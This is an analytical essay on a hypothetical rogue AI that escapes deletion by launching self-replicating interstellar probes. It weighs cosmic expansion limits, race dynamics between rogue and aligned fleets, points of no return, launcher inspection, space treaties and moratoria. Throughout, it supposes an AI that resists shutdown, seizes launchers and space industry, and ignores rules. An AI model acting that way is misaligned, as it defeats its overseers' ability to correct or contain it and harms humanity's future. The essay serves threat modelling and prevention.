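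Corbet identifies the weakest point in his own argument, which is that either all of these civilisations must decline to send such probes, or there must be enough of them for boredom to set in early. If each of 100,000 civilisations independently had a 1 in 10,000 chance of releasing self-replicating probes, the chance that none did would be about 1 in 22,000. For an even chance that none did, each could have at most about a 1 in 144,000 chance of a launch, including launches by accident or by escaped AI systems.

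Even if Corbet is right, his explanation offers little reassurance about a rogue AI. An AI that launches a seed to avoid deletion isn't looking for interesting neighbours, so it won't get bored, and it may fear its probes less than it fears its makers. His technological ceiling is also too high to help. He rules out Dyson spheres but accepts that probes could reach the nearest stars, and a heavy, slow probe might need little more technology than that.

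### Could probes already be here?

*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* argues that expansion would be hard to notice. A civilisation could send one small probe a year for 10,000 years. If each successful probe built two or three more, there would be between a million and a billion within a few million years, none of them using a noticeable share of a star's light. The paper infers from the absence of any such machine here that no old, stable civilisation within reach ever ran an automated industry in space. If so, the difficult step would come before that industry exists, and a rogue AI that already controlled mines and factories on the asteroids would have passed it.

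This argument implies that probes would be very hard to find, yet it uses our failure to find any as strong evidence. The search for alien technology in the Solar System has also been much neglected, according to Ellery, who expects the traces of asteroid mining to be hard to tell from those of natural processes. He suggests searching the Moon, which he considers an ideal base for building probes. A visiting probe could have built a simple nuclear reactor from lunar materials, which would have left unusual ratios of thorium to certain isotopes of neodymium or barium. He also suggests that a probe might have buried a gift for us, perhaps a universal constructor, in exchange for the resources it took.

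The gift is pure speculation, but a lunar mission could test for the isotopes. A positive result would be the best evidence yet that self-replicating probes can cross interstellar space, but we would learn little from a negative result at a few sites.

### Would other civilisations stop a rogue expansion?

If alien probes are already here, they might be here to stop others from expanding. Armstrong and Sandberg point out that any large civilisation would have to worry about criminal or oppressed groups escaping at high speed. The surest way to prevent this is to get everywhere first, with "police probes" that stay hidden until somebody tries to expand without permission. Such a network would also stop a rogue AI's probes, but it may not exist, and it might block human expansion too.

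Otherwise, any alien help is very far away. One informal estimate puts the nearest aliens more than 100 million light-years from Earth, on the reasoning that closer ones with a head start would already have arrived. Suppose they are 100 million light-years away, haven't begun to expand, and respond at 0.9c as soon as they see the launch. If the rogue fleet spreads at 0.5c, the two sides meet about 136 million years after the launch, 68 million light-years from Earth. By then, the AI would have held the Milky Way for well over 100 million years. Aliens could limit how far a rogue AI eventually spreads, but they couldn't save the stars that humans would have settled first.

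*Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence* (Naudé, 2023) argues that any advanced aliens we meet will probably be AI systems, and dangerous ones. They might need our resources or want to take them before we can expand, or they might follow the logic of *The Dark Forest* and strike first. In one game the paper describes, Earth chooses whether to broadcast, and an alien that hears the broadcast can reply, stay silent or strike. The alien gains nothing by replying or staying silent, but striking removes a possible future threat, so it strikes. Earth can foresee this, so it should keep quiet.

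The alien strikes in this game because the payoffs leave out any loss to the attacker, although Naudé notes elsewhere that a strike could give away the attacker's position. He also considers it almost certain that aliens exist because there are so many planets, the kind of reasoning that Sandberg and colleagues criticise. His recommendation to accelerate AI development as a precaution against alien AI is weaker still. If the first encounter is hundreds of millions of years away, we have time to spend a few more decades making our own AI safe.

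### Should we warn the neighbours?

Under a 2025 proposal, humans would broadcast a warning that Earth may soon produce a hostile superintelligence. The main concern is an AI that spreads by radio, sending instructions that would recreate it on any computer that ran them, so the broadcast would warn aliens not to run or build anything Earth sent them. It would also ask them to treat an AI better if it had treated its makers well, which might give our AI a reason to spare us. Humans would aim the broadcast at clusters of Sun-like stars in the Andromeda galaxy, partly because the AI would then have to wait millions of years to find out whether anyone had heard it.

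One critic called the broadcast a whimsical science-fiction idea. He objected that a signal would need enormous energy to be readable at such distances and that nobody knows where to aim it. He added that if older civilisations already had hidden probes here, the probes could pass on the news without our help. The reply was that the broadcast is meant more for the AI than for the aliens, since the AI couldn't be sure that nobody was listening. When a man shouts out of an open window that he is being attacked, neither he nor his attacker knows whether the police are outside.

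This comparison works only if the AI thinks somebody might be listening, and it could estimate the odds of that from the same silent sky we see. A broadcast would also do little about physical probes. An AI facing shutdown within months has no reason to care what happens when the message reaches Andromeda in 2.5 million years, and the stars its probes would reach first appear to be empty.

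## How much of the reachable universe would one launch forfeit?

A rogue launch could deprive humanity of anything from a few thousand stars to nearly everything it could ever have reached. The loss depends on how fast each side's probes travel, how soon humans follow, and whether humans would have settled other galaxies at all. Over billions of light-years, a tiny difference in speed matters more than a head start of centuries.

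### Why most galaxies are already out of reach

Space between groups of galaxies is expanding, and the expansion is accelerating. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, works out how far anything that leaves Earth today could get. In the long run, he calculates, the distances between groups will double about every 12 billion years. Imagine a map on which the galaxies stay where they are now while the scale keeps changing. Each time the distances double, light crosses only half as much of the map as it did during the previous doubling. If the doubling were already regular, light leaving today would cover:

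8.7 + 4.3 + 2.2 + … ≈ 17.3 billion light-years

The total never exceeds 17.3 billion light-years, however long the light travels. Space is currently expanding somewhat faster than this simple sum assumes, so Ord's limit is 16.5 billion light-years. The reachable universe is the sphere within that limit. It holds about 20 billion galaxies, less than 5 percent of those we can see, and 10²¹ to 10²³ stars.

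A probe that travels at a constant fraction of the speed of light covers that fraction of the distance light would cover in the same time. Volume grows with the cube of distance, so a probe at 0.1c could reach only a thousandth of the reachable universe.

*The Long-Term Future of Space Travel* (Heyl 2005) shows that the expansion of the universe slows a coasting probe, much as friction would. A rocket could overcome this by running its engine continuously, but no known engine could run for long enough. A self-replicating fleet could instead stop at galaxies along the way and launch new probes at full speed. *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (Olson 2022) finds that a frontier that advances by many such hops moves at a nearly constant speed. The time spent settling each galaxy hardly slows it down, because a hop of 6 million light-years at 0.5c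 already takes 12 million years.

Armstrong and Sandberg instead model probes that fly directly from here to every galaxy within reach, coasting on the way. They estimate that the probes could reach 116 million galaxies at 0.5c, 762 million at 0.8c and 4.13 billion at 0.99c. Probes at 0.5c could therefore reach less than 3 percent as many galaxies as probes at 0.99c. These numbers are lower than Ord's partly because Armstrong and Sandberg count only bright galaxies, using a total from *A Map of the Universe*.

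The next table gives shares of the reachable universe to avoid mixing the two counts. Its last column extends Armstrong and Sandberg's calculation to other speeds and compares the results with Heyl's limit for light, about 15.5 billion light-years on their figures.

| Probe speed | Fleet that relaunches at full speed | Direct flights that coast |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1c | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 0.2c (slow case) | 0.8% | 0.1% |
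| 0.5c (medium case) | 12.5% | 1.8% |
| 0.8c | 51% | 12% |
| 0.9c (fast case) | 73% | 24% |
| 0.99c | 97% | 64% |

People sometimes apply the cube rule to direct flights as well. In the medium case, this overstates what the probes could reach by a factor of seven.

### If nobody follows

If nobody else expands, the rogue AI can take everything its probes reach. In the medium case, that is about 2.5 billion galaxies by Ord's count, provided the fleet relaunches along the way. The fleet would need about 30 billion years to reach half of them.

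Later probes could travel faster than the first. An AI trying to escape might manage to launch only a heavy craft at 0.1c, but a colony with the whole energy output of a star could build better launchers and brakes. If the colony's probes travelled at 0.9c, the AI's eventual share of the reachable universe would be 73 percent instead of 0.1 percent.

An AI with purely local goals might stop much earlier. Bostrom argued that it would still want distant resources, but Olson replies that this gives it no reason to settle a galaxy that can never send a signal back. By his formula, colonies can still signal home only within this share of the reachable universe:

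share = (v / (1 + v))³

Here v is the frontier's speed as a fraction of c. At v = 0.9, the share is 11 percent, so an AI with purely local goals should leave most of its possible territory empty. Olson warns that this restraint would require all colonies to keep the same values over cosmic time. If each colony has its own reason to settle the next galaxy, expansion continues even if the original goal has drifted.

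How much humanity forfeits in this case depends on why nobody followed. If humans wanted to settle the galaxies but the AI got there first, they lose whatever they would have settled. If they would have stayed home anyway, they lose only the option to settle the galaxies later.

### If humans follow at the same speed

Suppose aligned probes launch 100 years after the rogue probes, and both travel at 0.5c. The rogue probes stay 50 light-years ahead and reach any shared destination first. Humans keep the Solar System and any places the rogue probes miss.

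If a rogue probe fails at a galaxy, its replacement might come from another galaxy 6 million light-years away and take 12 million years to arrive, while the human probe would get there a century after the failure. If a tenth of the rogue probes failed in this way and the human probes were reliable, humans could take nearly a tenth of the galaxies.

The two sides' speeds would also never be exactly equal. On a flight of 10 billion years, a difference of one part in 100 million changes the arrival time by a century, the AI's entire lead. If speeds on both sides varied at random by about one part in a million, arrival times would vary by about 10,000 years, and the rogue probe would arrive first at only 50.3 percent of such distant galaxies. The head start still matters for nearby galaxies. A flight to Andromeda takes about 5 million years, so the same variation in speed changes the arrival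 time by only about 5 years.

### If humans follow faster

If the rogue fleet spreads at 0.5c and the aligned expansion at 0.9c, the overtaking formula shows how far the AI gets before humans pass it. With a 100-year lead:

0.5 × 0.9 × 100 / (0.9 − 0.5) ≈ 112 light-years

At the density given earlier, the AI keeps a core of about 21,000 stars, less than a ten-millionth of the Milky Way, and humans get everything beyond it.

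Humans wouldn't need such a large advantage. If δ is the fraction by which their frontier is faster, the share of the humans' eventual range that the AI keeps is:

share kept = (head start / (δ × 16.5 billion years))³

If the AI launches 100 years before humans but humans travel 1 percent faster, at around 0.9c, the AI keeps a core about 9,000 light-years in radius, entirely within our galaxy. Even a speed advantage of just under 8 parts in a billion would give humans half of everything reachable. If the rogue fleet were slightly faster instead, it could start later than humans and still take almost everything.

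The assumption that human probes would keep their speed advantage is weak. The AI would remain confined only if its colonies kept building slower probes for billions of years, even after human probes had flown past them. A colony that matched the human probes' speed before they overtook it could stay ahead.

### If the AI sent a single seed

A single seed has to build an industry before it can send anything onward, which gives humans time. Suppose it flies at 0.5c to a star 10 light-years away and has a settling delay of 10 years, so the colony is ready to launch in year 30. Suppose both sides then spread at 0.9c, the AI from the colony and humans from the Sun.

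The two frontiers are like ripples from two stones dropped into a pond at slightly different times. For a distant galaxy, the winner depends on the direction in which it lies. Galaxies on the colony's side of the sky tend to go to the colony, and those on the opposite side to the humans. The colony's share of them is:

share = ½ × (1 − v × (T₁ − T₂) / d)

Here T₁ and T₂ are the years in which the colony and the humans start spreading, and d is the distance between them in light-years. If the formula gives a number below 0 or above 1, one side gets everything.

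| Humans start to spread in | The AI's share of distant galaxies |
|---|---|
| Year 18 or earlier | 0% |
| Year 25 | 27.5% |
| Year 30 | 50% |
| Year 35 | 72.5% |
| Year 42 or later | 100% |

Between years 19 and 41, each year of delay reduces the human share by 4.5 percentage points, or about 650 million galaxies by Ord's count. Random differences in speed would make the division less sharp for the most distant galaxies, but for the nearest ones it would be almost as sharp as the table suggests.

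A longer settling delay helps humans greatly. If the colony needed 500 years, humans could wait until year 508 and still get everything. They would also start with the Solar System's mines and factories, while the colony would have only what fitted in the seed. Sending seeds to several stars would improve the AI's chances, because the fastest-growing colony could begin the expansion.

Armstrong and Sandberg likewise doubt that escaped probes would take a large fraction of the universe. They consider a fugitive group that flies towards the edge of the reachable universe, too fast for anyone to catch. An AI that did this might survive in one remote galaxy, but humans would have billions of years to settle the galaxies in between. But they assume that the fugitives leave behind a powerful civilisation that could expand if it wanted to. The loss would be much larger if humans remained on Earth.

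### Would careful colonisers lose the race?

According to a thought experiment from 2012, a civilisation that wants to fill the stars with happy lives would expand almost exactly as fast as one that cares only about expansion. Both civilisations' probes need an AI, star maps and a vast library of engineering knowledge. Adding instructions about what to do after the expansion might increase the stored data by one part in a billion and slow the probe by one part in a trillion. Over 10 billion light-years, the first civilisation would then fall behind by a hundredth of a light-year.

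The careful side would also have to postpone its real aims. Like its rival, it would first use each new galaxy to spread as fast as possible, and it would build happy societies there only when the galaxy could no longer help the frontier advance. Ord estimates that stars will turn less than 0.1 percent of their mass into starlight, so the light missed during the delay would hardly matter if a civilisation could use the rest of that mass, for instance by dropping matter into black holes.

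This argument works only if the speed penalty is that small. Suppose the two sides start at the same time from stars 10 light-years apart. A penalty of one part in a trillion would barely affect how they divided the galaxies 10 billion light-years away. At one part in a billion, the slower side would arrive 10 light-years behind and lose nearly all of those galaxies. If the careful side travelled in hops of 6 million light-years and paused for a year at each galaxy to check that its probes still had the right goal, it would be about 1,700 years behind after 10 billion light-years. It could avoid most of these pauses by flying directly to distant galaxies, but its probes would then lose speed as they coasted.

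The argument also depends on the colonies behaving like ruthless expanders for billions of years while keeping their original goals. If those goals drifted, the careful side might win the race but never create the societies it set out to build.

### If the acceleration fades

All these shares assume that dark energy, the unknown cause of the acceleration, stays constant. Schilling (2026), in *Dark energy could be fading*, reports that a survey of millions of galaxies has cast doubt on this. He adds that some data hint at a remote possibility that the universe will eventually collapse. *Does Early Dark Energy Absorb the DESI Late-Time Dynamics Signal?* (2026) says that if the trend continues, the acceleration could weaken and eventually stop. The evidence isn't settled, and according to *Dark Energy After DESI DR2* (2026), its strength depends on which datasets researchers combine. Lea (2026),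 in *Dark energy is still accelerating the expansion of the universe*, reported in June that the expansion is still accelerating for now.

According to the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025), such a horizon exists only if the expansion accelerates. Ord finds that a modest weakening of dark energy would still leave a finite number of galaxies within reach. If the acceleration stopped permanently and the universe didn't collapse, there would be no fixed limit on the number of reachable galaxies. The supply of useful matter might still be finite, because most matter may decay before anybody arrives, and other civilisations would eventually block the way.

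If the reachable universe had no limit, a head start would matter even less and speed even more. A faster aligned expansion would still confine the rogue AI to a core 112 light-years in radius, but that core would be a smaller share of the total. However, if careful colonisers were permanently slower than a rival, even by one part in a trillion, the rival would eventually surround them.

### What are the lost galaxies worth?

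Bostrom's 2003 essay *Astronomical Waste* makes the best-known case that losing the stars within reach would be an enormous loss. It argues that if happy lives are good wherever and whenever people live them, nearly all the value of the future lies beyond Earth. By his later estimates, Earth could support about 10¹⁶ more people over the next billion years, while the reachable stars could support about 10³⁵ human lives, or 10⁵⁸ digital minds.

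On the same view, humans have no reason to rush into space. Ord calculates that each year of waiting puts about three galaxies out of reach, or one part in 5 billion of the total. At that rate, losing 1 percent would take about 50 million years. *Astronomical Waste* concludes that reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years. Delay can matter far more when there is a rival. In the example with a single seed, waiting one year at the wrong moment lost humans about 200 million times as many galaxies as a year's wait normally would.

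Many people doubt that value grows in proportion to resources. The next table shows how much value humans lose on three views of this relationship, assuming that 10²² stars are within reach. On the middle view, each tenfold increase in the number of stars adds the same value.

| What humans keep | Every star counts equally | Every tenfold increase counts equally | One star is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
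| Half the stars | 50% | 1.4% | 0% |
| One galaxy of 10¹¹ stars | Almost 100% | 50% | 0% |
| The Sun | Almost 100% | 100% | 0% |

On the middle view, keeping one galaxy matters much more than winning a larger share of the rest. A rogue AI that took half the reachable universe would, on this view, do little harm, but one that confined humans to the solar system would be a catastrophe.

Some philosophers reject the calculation because they think people who never exist lose nothing, so an empty galaxy is not a loss to anybody. On this view, the launch could still harm people alive at the time by threatening them or ruining their plans, but the number of galaxies forfeited would matter much less.

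By Olson's formula, if a civilisation spread at 0.9c, 85 percent of its territory could never send a signal home. Someone who cares only about what people at home can learn or use should ignore that part. Olson compares its inhabitants to distant descendants whom we will never meet but may still want to live well. The comparison is convincing for anyone who already cares about such descendants, but it gives other people no reason to care.

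### Would the AI's own future count?

So far, every galaxy the AI takes has counted as worthless. That may be right for a galaxy full of paperclips, but a rogue AI might also create conscious minds, either on purpose or because its work requires them. The loss is then:

loss = share taken × (value of a human galaxy − value of an AI galaxy)

If the AI takes half the galaxies and each is worth a fifth as much as it would have been under human control, the launch forfeits 40 percent of the possible value. It would forfeit 50 percent if the AI's galaxies were worth nothing. If they are as good as ours would have been, the launch forfeits nothing by this measure, and someone who shared Moravec's enthusiasm for robot successors might welcome it.

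The AI's galaxies would be worse than empty ones if it used vast numbers of minds that suffered. If each of those galaxies were as bad as a human galaxy was good, losing half the reachable universe to the AI would cancel out all the value of the half that humans kept.

Nobody knows which of these is most likely, because nobody knows what a rogue AI would want or whether its machines would be conscious. The value of a galaxy settled by humans is uncertain too. Ord points out that a civilisation's values might drift so far over billions of years that something very different takes its place, and he doesn't know whether that would generally be better or worse. We can therefore use the number of galaxies at stake to judge how much the outcome could matter, but not how much better humans would use them.

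## When does the loss become irreversible, and what could be done before then?

A rogue launch would not necessarily make the loss irreversible right away. Humans could lose the first star within a few years and still win almost all the others, as long as they kept an industry of their own and could send faster probes. But they would have far more options, and cheaper ones, before the AI had a launcher.

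### Existential catastrophe and the point of no return

In 2002 Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that could wipe out intelligent life that originated on Earth or permanently and drastically limit its potential. Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Neither definition requires anyone to die, so an AI that left everybody alive on a healthy Earth but took all the other stars would have caused an existential catastrophe if most of humanity's potential lies among those stars. If the AI escaped but never held more than a few thousand stars, the loss would be permanent but too small to qualify.

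The last chance to prevent a catastrophe can come long before the catastrophe. In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, Kokotajlo (2020) defines the point of no return as the day when people trying to reduce the risk from AI lose the ability to do much about it. In one of his examples, a superhuman AI is still confined, but nobody knows how to align it and other developers will soon release their own. Those systems might need years to conquer the world, but it is already too late to stop them. He adds that people may lose their influence gradually, over several years.

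One critic objected that a point of no return depends on what you can do about the problem. If you have a net that can stop a falling ball at up to 20 metres a second, the point of no return comes about two seconds after the ball starts to fall, but a stronger net would give you longer. Similarly, the last date on which humans could catch a probe depends on how fast a pursuer they can build. Kokotajlo replied that he had always meant the term to be relative to a particular group of people and the influence they have now.

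The philosopher William MacAskill discusses the related idea of "lock-in" in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought. He adopts a definition by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, under which a feature of the future is locked in at a given time if there was notable uncertainty about it before then and much less afterwards. MacAskill points out that there is no sharp line between lock-in and other lasting effects under this definition.

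### From launcher to second launch

The table applies this to the story of the cornered AI, for a one-tonne probe that flies to the nearest star at 0.5c. It assumes that the probe can brake and that the colony starts with 1 megawatt of power and doubles it every year.

| Moment | Years after launch | What humans could still save |
|---|---|---|
| The AI gains a launcher nobody can shut down | Before launch | Everything, if they destroy the launcher or defeat the AI in time |
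| The AI launches | 0 | Nearly everything, perhaps including the target star |
| The last pursuer at 0.9c that could arrive first departs | 3.7 | All other stars, and the target star by force |
| The colony has enough energy to launch a seed | 28 | Any star that humans can reach before the colony's probes |
| The colony uses its star's whole output | 76 | The same, but probably not the colony's star |

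Even if nobody can switch off the launcher, the AI can't send all its probes at once. In the story, it spends about three days collecting the energy for each probe, so launching all thirty takes about 90 days. If humans destroyed the launcher after 30 days, only ten would have left. If each had an independent 10 percent chance of founding a colony, this would reduce the chance of at least one colony from 96 to 65 percent. Each launch therefore makes an irreversible loss more likely, and destroying the launcher at any time before the last launch would reduce the risk.

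After the launch, humans would need a probe that can chase the AI's. If building one that could reach 0.9c and stop took ten years, they would have to start more than six years before the AI launched. If humans had no launcher of their own, their last chance to save the target star would come before the AI's launch.

On these assumptions, a colony has enough energy for its first launch almost half a century before it uses its star's whole output, though building the launcher would take additional time. Until that first launch, humans have one small colony to destroy or contain, but afterwards they might have to do the same at several stars.

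The colony's own star becomes very hard to recover once the colony is strong enough to defend itself. *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, also from Forethought, argues that if star systems are much easier to defend than to conquer, whoever holds them at the start could keep them indefinitely. Owners might trade or give away some systems, but the original distribution would still strongly influence the final one.

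Distant galaxies have a separate point of no return. In the earlier example of a single seed, humans lost them gradually, over about 22 years around the colony's first onward launch. If humans could spread faster than the colony, they would have much longer before losing these galaxies. The colony's first star might be beyond recovery decades before the rest of the universe was.

### What if the AI has already won on Earth?

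An AI that can launch seeds has mines, factories and enormous amounts of energy. One might object that such an AI has probably already defeated humanity, in which case humans would lose access to other stars whether or not it launched.

One account supports this objection by dividing the competition for humanity's future into three stages, in which somebody might gain control of first the Earth, then the Solar System and finally the galaxy. A later stage matters only if nobody wins an earlier one. The author guesses that the first stage determines about 70 percent of the long-term future and the second about 30 percent, leaving almost nothing for the third.

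The account compares two rivals who both want the galaxy. One sends a craft to Alpha Centauri to build a Dyson swarm there, and the other builds a swarm around the Sun. The second gets its energy sooner and more cheaply, and could then block the laser that the first rival's craft needs to accelerate or brake. An early start also matters a great deal, because a swarm can use its energy to build more of itself. The author estimates that a swarm would grow to about 80 times its original size in four years, so someone who started then would have to invest $40 billion to match an initial $500 million.

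This is a good argument for securing the Solar System first if that is an option, but an AI about to be deleted doesn't have that option. According to the same account, defenders have a large advantage once they have Dyson swarms. That is hard to reconcile with its dismissal of the third stage, because anyone who reached an empty star early enough could then keep it.

The launch matters most if humans would otherwise have won. In the story of the cornered AI, they delete every copy on Earth and, without the launch, would have had the whole reachable universe to themselves. The launch could also matter if the AI controlled industry in space but not on Earth. In the three-stage account, an asteroid-mining company gets a five-year lead in building solar collectors because it already has the infrastructure. An AI that ran such a company's machines could have the same lead. Forethought has discussed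 whether a lead in space could make up for falling behind on Earth, and it lists as one advantage that industry in space can use material already there instead of launching it from the ground. If the AI launched a seed from space, humans couldn't get it back even if they eventually retook the mines.

A third case is an AI that takes over but treats humans fairly well. MacAskill suggests in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* that an AI that cared somewhat about humanity might take over without violence. It could control everything beyond the Solar System but leave people a flourishing, self-governing society on Earth, in which case humans would lose little beyond access to the rest of the universe.

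The objection is still right that most of the danger may come from defeat on Earth. But people planning how to shut down a rogue AI should also consider its launcher. Suppose they have a 60 percent chance of defeating the AI if they attack its computers first, and a 30 percent chance that it escapes even if they win. If they attack the launcher first, they have a 55 percent chance of winning and a 3 percent chance of an escape. Suppose also that an escape costs humans half the reachable universe, and that losing on Earth costs them all of it. These numbers are invented. The share they can expect to keep is:

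computers first: 0.60 × (1 − 0.30 × 0.5) = 51 percent

launcher first: 0.55 × (1 − 0.03 × 0.5) ≈ 54 percent

People fighting a rogue AI should attack its probe launcher before its computers, even though this makes them less likely to win on Earth. If they were confident of outrunning the escaped probes, they should attack the computers first, because an escape would do them almost no harm.

### Does the first launch decide everything?

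In *Capturing the cosmos*, Olson expects somebody to launch a self-replicating probe late this century. Intelligent life could then fill the Milky Way within a million years and the nearby group of galaxies within 20 million. He concludes that a single launch could shape the future of millions of galaxies, but he thinks a rival who launches later with faster probes could still get to them first. Probes flying at 0.51c would reach the nearest large galaxy about 100,000 years before probes flying at 0.5c, even if they launched a thousand years later.

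Whoever launches first has an incentive to stop anyone else from ever launching faster probes, because they can't otherwise be sure that their own will win. Olson worries that a sufficiently fanatical group might sacrifice the Earth for the sake of the galaxies. A rogue AI with copies still in the Solar System would have the same incentive, so humans should not assume that its escape ends the struggle there.

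Olson doubts that an AI would launch the probes, and expects a small, secretive, cult-like group to do it instead. He thinks instructions that confine an AI to a small region of space should be relatively easy to write, unlike instructions to "make everyone happy". This is reasonable, since "stay inside the Solar System" is fairly precise. But a misaligned AI might not care about following even a clear rule.

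In *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, Jordan Stone argues that a system of governance should be in place before the first interstellar mission, even a well-meant one. He considers several dangers that might destroy a civilisation spread across a galaxy, including hostile self-replicating machines, misaligned superintelligence and vacuum decay. (Vacuum decay is a hypothetical change in the basic state of space that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.) Settling more stars protects people against local disasters but also creates more places where somebody could start one of these. If each of N independent civilisations has a probability p of doing so, the chance that at least one does is:

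1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

For example, if p is one in a million, the chance is 63 percent with a million civilisations and practically 100 percent with a billion.

Stone lists six requirements for a system that could prevent this. It would have to:

- spread at least as fast as the settlers
- be impossible to overthrow or avoid
- know every route to such a catastrophe or to suffering on an astronomical scale
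- see any activity that might lead to one
- have the power to stop it
- deal with any alien civilisations that emerge

He admits that the middle requirements more or less describe God and that the whole system sounds authoritarian. He wants to settle the matter before anyone leaves, because colonies might later drift apart or refuse to join.

Stone's formula assumes that the civilisations make their decisions independently. If they all ran AI systems with the same reliable goals, adding more civilisations might hardly increase the risk. Nobody knows whether most of the dangers are real. Stone guesses that there is a 50 percent chance that vacuum decay is possible. A system that nobody can overthrow could itself be an existential catastrophe if it had bad values.

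He also qualifies the idea that the first launch is the point of no return. An early mission would probably be slow, and its settlers might not hurry to the next star, so a later, faster mission could catch up and invite them to join the system. Rogue probes might be slow too, but they would spread as soon as they could and would have no reason to accept the invitation.

### Watching for launchers

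A launcher able to send a tonne to another star needs a great deal of power, and usually a very large structure. Humans could therefore look for one before anybody used it. The equations for a laser sail suggest what inspectors should measure. For speeds well below that of light, the speed a probe reaches before the beam becomes wider than its sail is:

speed ≈ √(2 × power × array width × sail width / (mass × c × wavelength))

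Doubling either the beam's power or the array's width raises the craft's speed by 41 percent, so a treaty would have to limit their product. With light of a one-micrometre wavelength, keeping a one-tonne craft with a one-kilometre sail to 0.01c would mean limiting the beam to 135 gigawatts for an array 10 kilometres wide, and to 1.35 gigawatts for one 1,000 kilometres wide.

Such a limit would hardly interfere with travel inside the Solar System. With the smaller array, the same craft could reach Neptune in about five weeks, but it would take over 400 years to reach Proxima Centauri, leaving a pursuer plenty of time. Lighter craft would go faster, but even the sail alone, at about 200 kilograms, could reach only about 0.022c.

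Inspectors would also have to look for large rockets, which don't need a fixed launcher. The 400-tonne craft with a magnetic sail would weigh about 1,100 tonnes at departure if a fusion rocket with an exhaust speed of 0.1c accelerated it to 0.1c. If the rocket burned its fuel over a year, its exhaust would carry nearly 10 terawatts, about half the rate at which the world uses energy. The exhaust would be hard to miss, but by then the craft would already be leaving, so inspectors would need to find the engine and fuel beforehand.

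Inspections would be of little use without a way to act on the findings. Large lasers and power stations in space would have many peaceful uses, so finding one wouldn't show what its operator intended. The operator might itself be an AI that nobody yet suspected. MacAskill suggests that military AI should come from several providers, as one way to stop a small group from using it to seize power. Control of a launcher could be divided in a similar way, with one organisation controlling its power supply and another its optics, and with people able to disconnect either. The inspectors should also avoid relying on the AI they are inspecting.

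### What does space law require?

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 remains the basis of space law, and more than 110 countries have joined it. It makes states responsible for what their citizens and companies do in space, and requires them to authorise and continuously supervise private activities. No state may claim the Moon or any other celestial body as its territory. States may not put nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit or station them elsewhere in space. They must also consult one another before an activity that might seriously interfere with other states' activities.

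The duty to supervise is probably the part of the treaty most useful for preventing an escape. If a company let an AI run its asteroid mines, the state that authorised the company would still be responsible for the mines. The treaty doesn't define adequate supervision of an AI, which its drafters had no reason to consider.

The Outer Space Treaty gives member states a right to inspect each other's installations on the Moon and other celestial bodies, provided they give notice and allow visits in return. That could cover a factory on an asteroid but not a laser array floating in space. The treaty doesn't mention self-replicating machines or travel to other stars, and its ban on weapons of mass destruction does not clearly cover a laser built to push spacecraft. The treaty also has no enforcement agency, and a state can leave with a year's notice.

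It is also unclear how the ban on claiming territory applies to taking resources. Since 2015, American law has allowed citizens and companies to own and sell what they extract from asteroids. The Artemis Accords, which are non-binding and led by the United States, also support extracting resources. MacAskill says it remains uncertain which private uses would violate the treaty. According to the three-stage account, each step in building a Dyson swarm has a legal precedent, so a company could build one legally.

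### A moratorium on interstellar launches

MacAskill wants rules about space early for two reasons. First, sunlight in the Solar System could provide about a billion times as much energy as falls on the Earth, so a country or company that took most of it might turn a temporary lead into permanent dominance. Second, nearly all the resources that anyone will ever use are outside the Solar System, where the first allocation could last for a very long time. He presents his proposals as ideas to investigate and expects many to be mistaken.

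One proposal, which MacAskill credits to Ord, is to add a clause to new space laws and treaties. The clause would allow travel beyond the Solar System only with international agreement, or only if inspectors had verified that a mission was for science and not for taking resources. MacAskill thinks governments might accept this without much resistance, because they consider rapid expansion into space extremely unlikely in the next few decades. Rules could also take effect automatically, for instance when the space economy reached 1 percent of the Earth's.

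Olson explains why a permanent ban on interstellar expansion might fail. If a single probe escaped after a thousand years, the universe would end up the same as if there had never been a ban. To have a 90 percent chance of lasting that long, a ban could have no more than about a 1 in 9,500 chance of failing in any one year. A 50-year moratorium is much less demanding, since it would have a 95 percent chance of lasting even with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing each year.

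MacAskill wants major laws of this kind to expire unless people renew them, perhaps every 20 years. He cites Intelsat, an international project to build a satellite communications network. It began under interim agreements. Countries started negotiating permanent ones after five years, and these came into force four years later. He says the temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

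Waiting would cost very little if nobody else launched. At Ord's rate, a 50-year moratorium would put only about 150 galaxies out of range.

A rogue AI would ignore the moratorium, but escaping would still be harder with no launcher to seize, and building one would look more suspicious if nobody was allowed to. However, humans without a launcher couldn't send a pursuer. They could keep one in reserve under joint control, but that would make sense only if the AI was more likely to get a launcher some other way than by seizing that one.

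### Expanding first

Humans could instead send out their own probes before a rogue AI does. Olson suggests that even people who oppose settling the universe might have to do this. Their probes would occupy each world, use as few of its resources as possible and prevent anyone else from settling there.

Expanding first could be a disaster if the AI systems running the probes were misaligned, because humans would then have launched the rogue fleet themselves. Doing it safely therefore requires much of the same alignment progress that would make a rogue AI less likely. Expanding first also requires launchers, which a rogue AI might seize.

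Even probes that did exactly what their makers wanted could lock in bad values. Olson expects a race to favour people who are absolutely certain of their cause, since they can't change their minds after the launch. MacAskill includes widespread space settlement among the events this century that could permanently affect how good the future is. Many people in earlier societies accepted slavery, and humans today may be making mistakes just as serious without knowing it.

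If waiting would allow better decisions, humans can compare that gain with the risk of losing everything to a rogue AI in the meantime. They should wait if:

risk of losing everything < 1 − (value if they launch now / value if they launch later)

Suppose an immediate launch would achieve 30 percent of the best possible future, and a launch after a century of careful thought would achieve 60 percent. Humans should wait unless the risk of losing that future to rogue probes during the century is above 50 percent. If waiting would only improve the result from 55 to 60 percent, they should launch now if the risk is above about 8 percent. Nobody can estimate any of these figures well, but the comparison shows that the danger of rogue probes alone isn't enough to justify a hasty launch.

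A compromise would be to send caretaker probes that hold the stars and wait for instructions from home. Because light travels faster than any probe, instructions sent even a million years after the launch could reach nearly every galaxy that the probes could. But if the probes were fast, replies from most of those galaxies could never reach home, so people there would have to trust that the caretakers had followed their instructions. Anyone who stole the command codes, including a rogue AI still in the Solar System, could take over the fleet without launching a probe.
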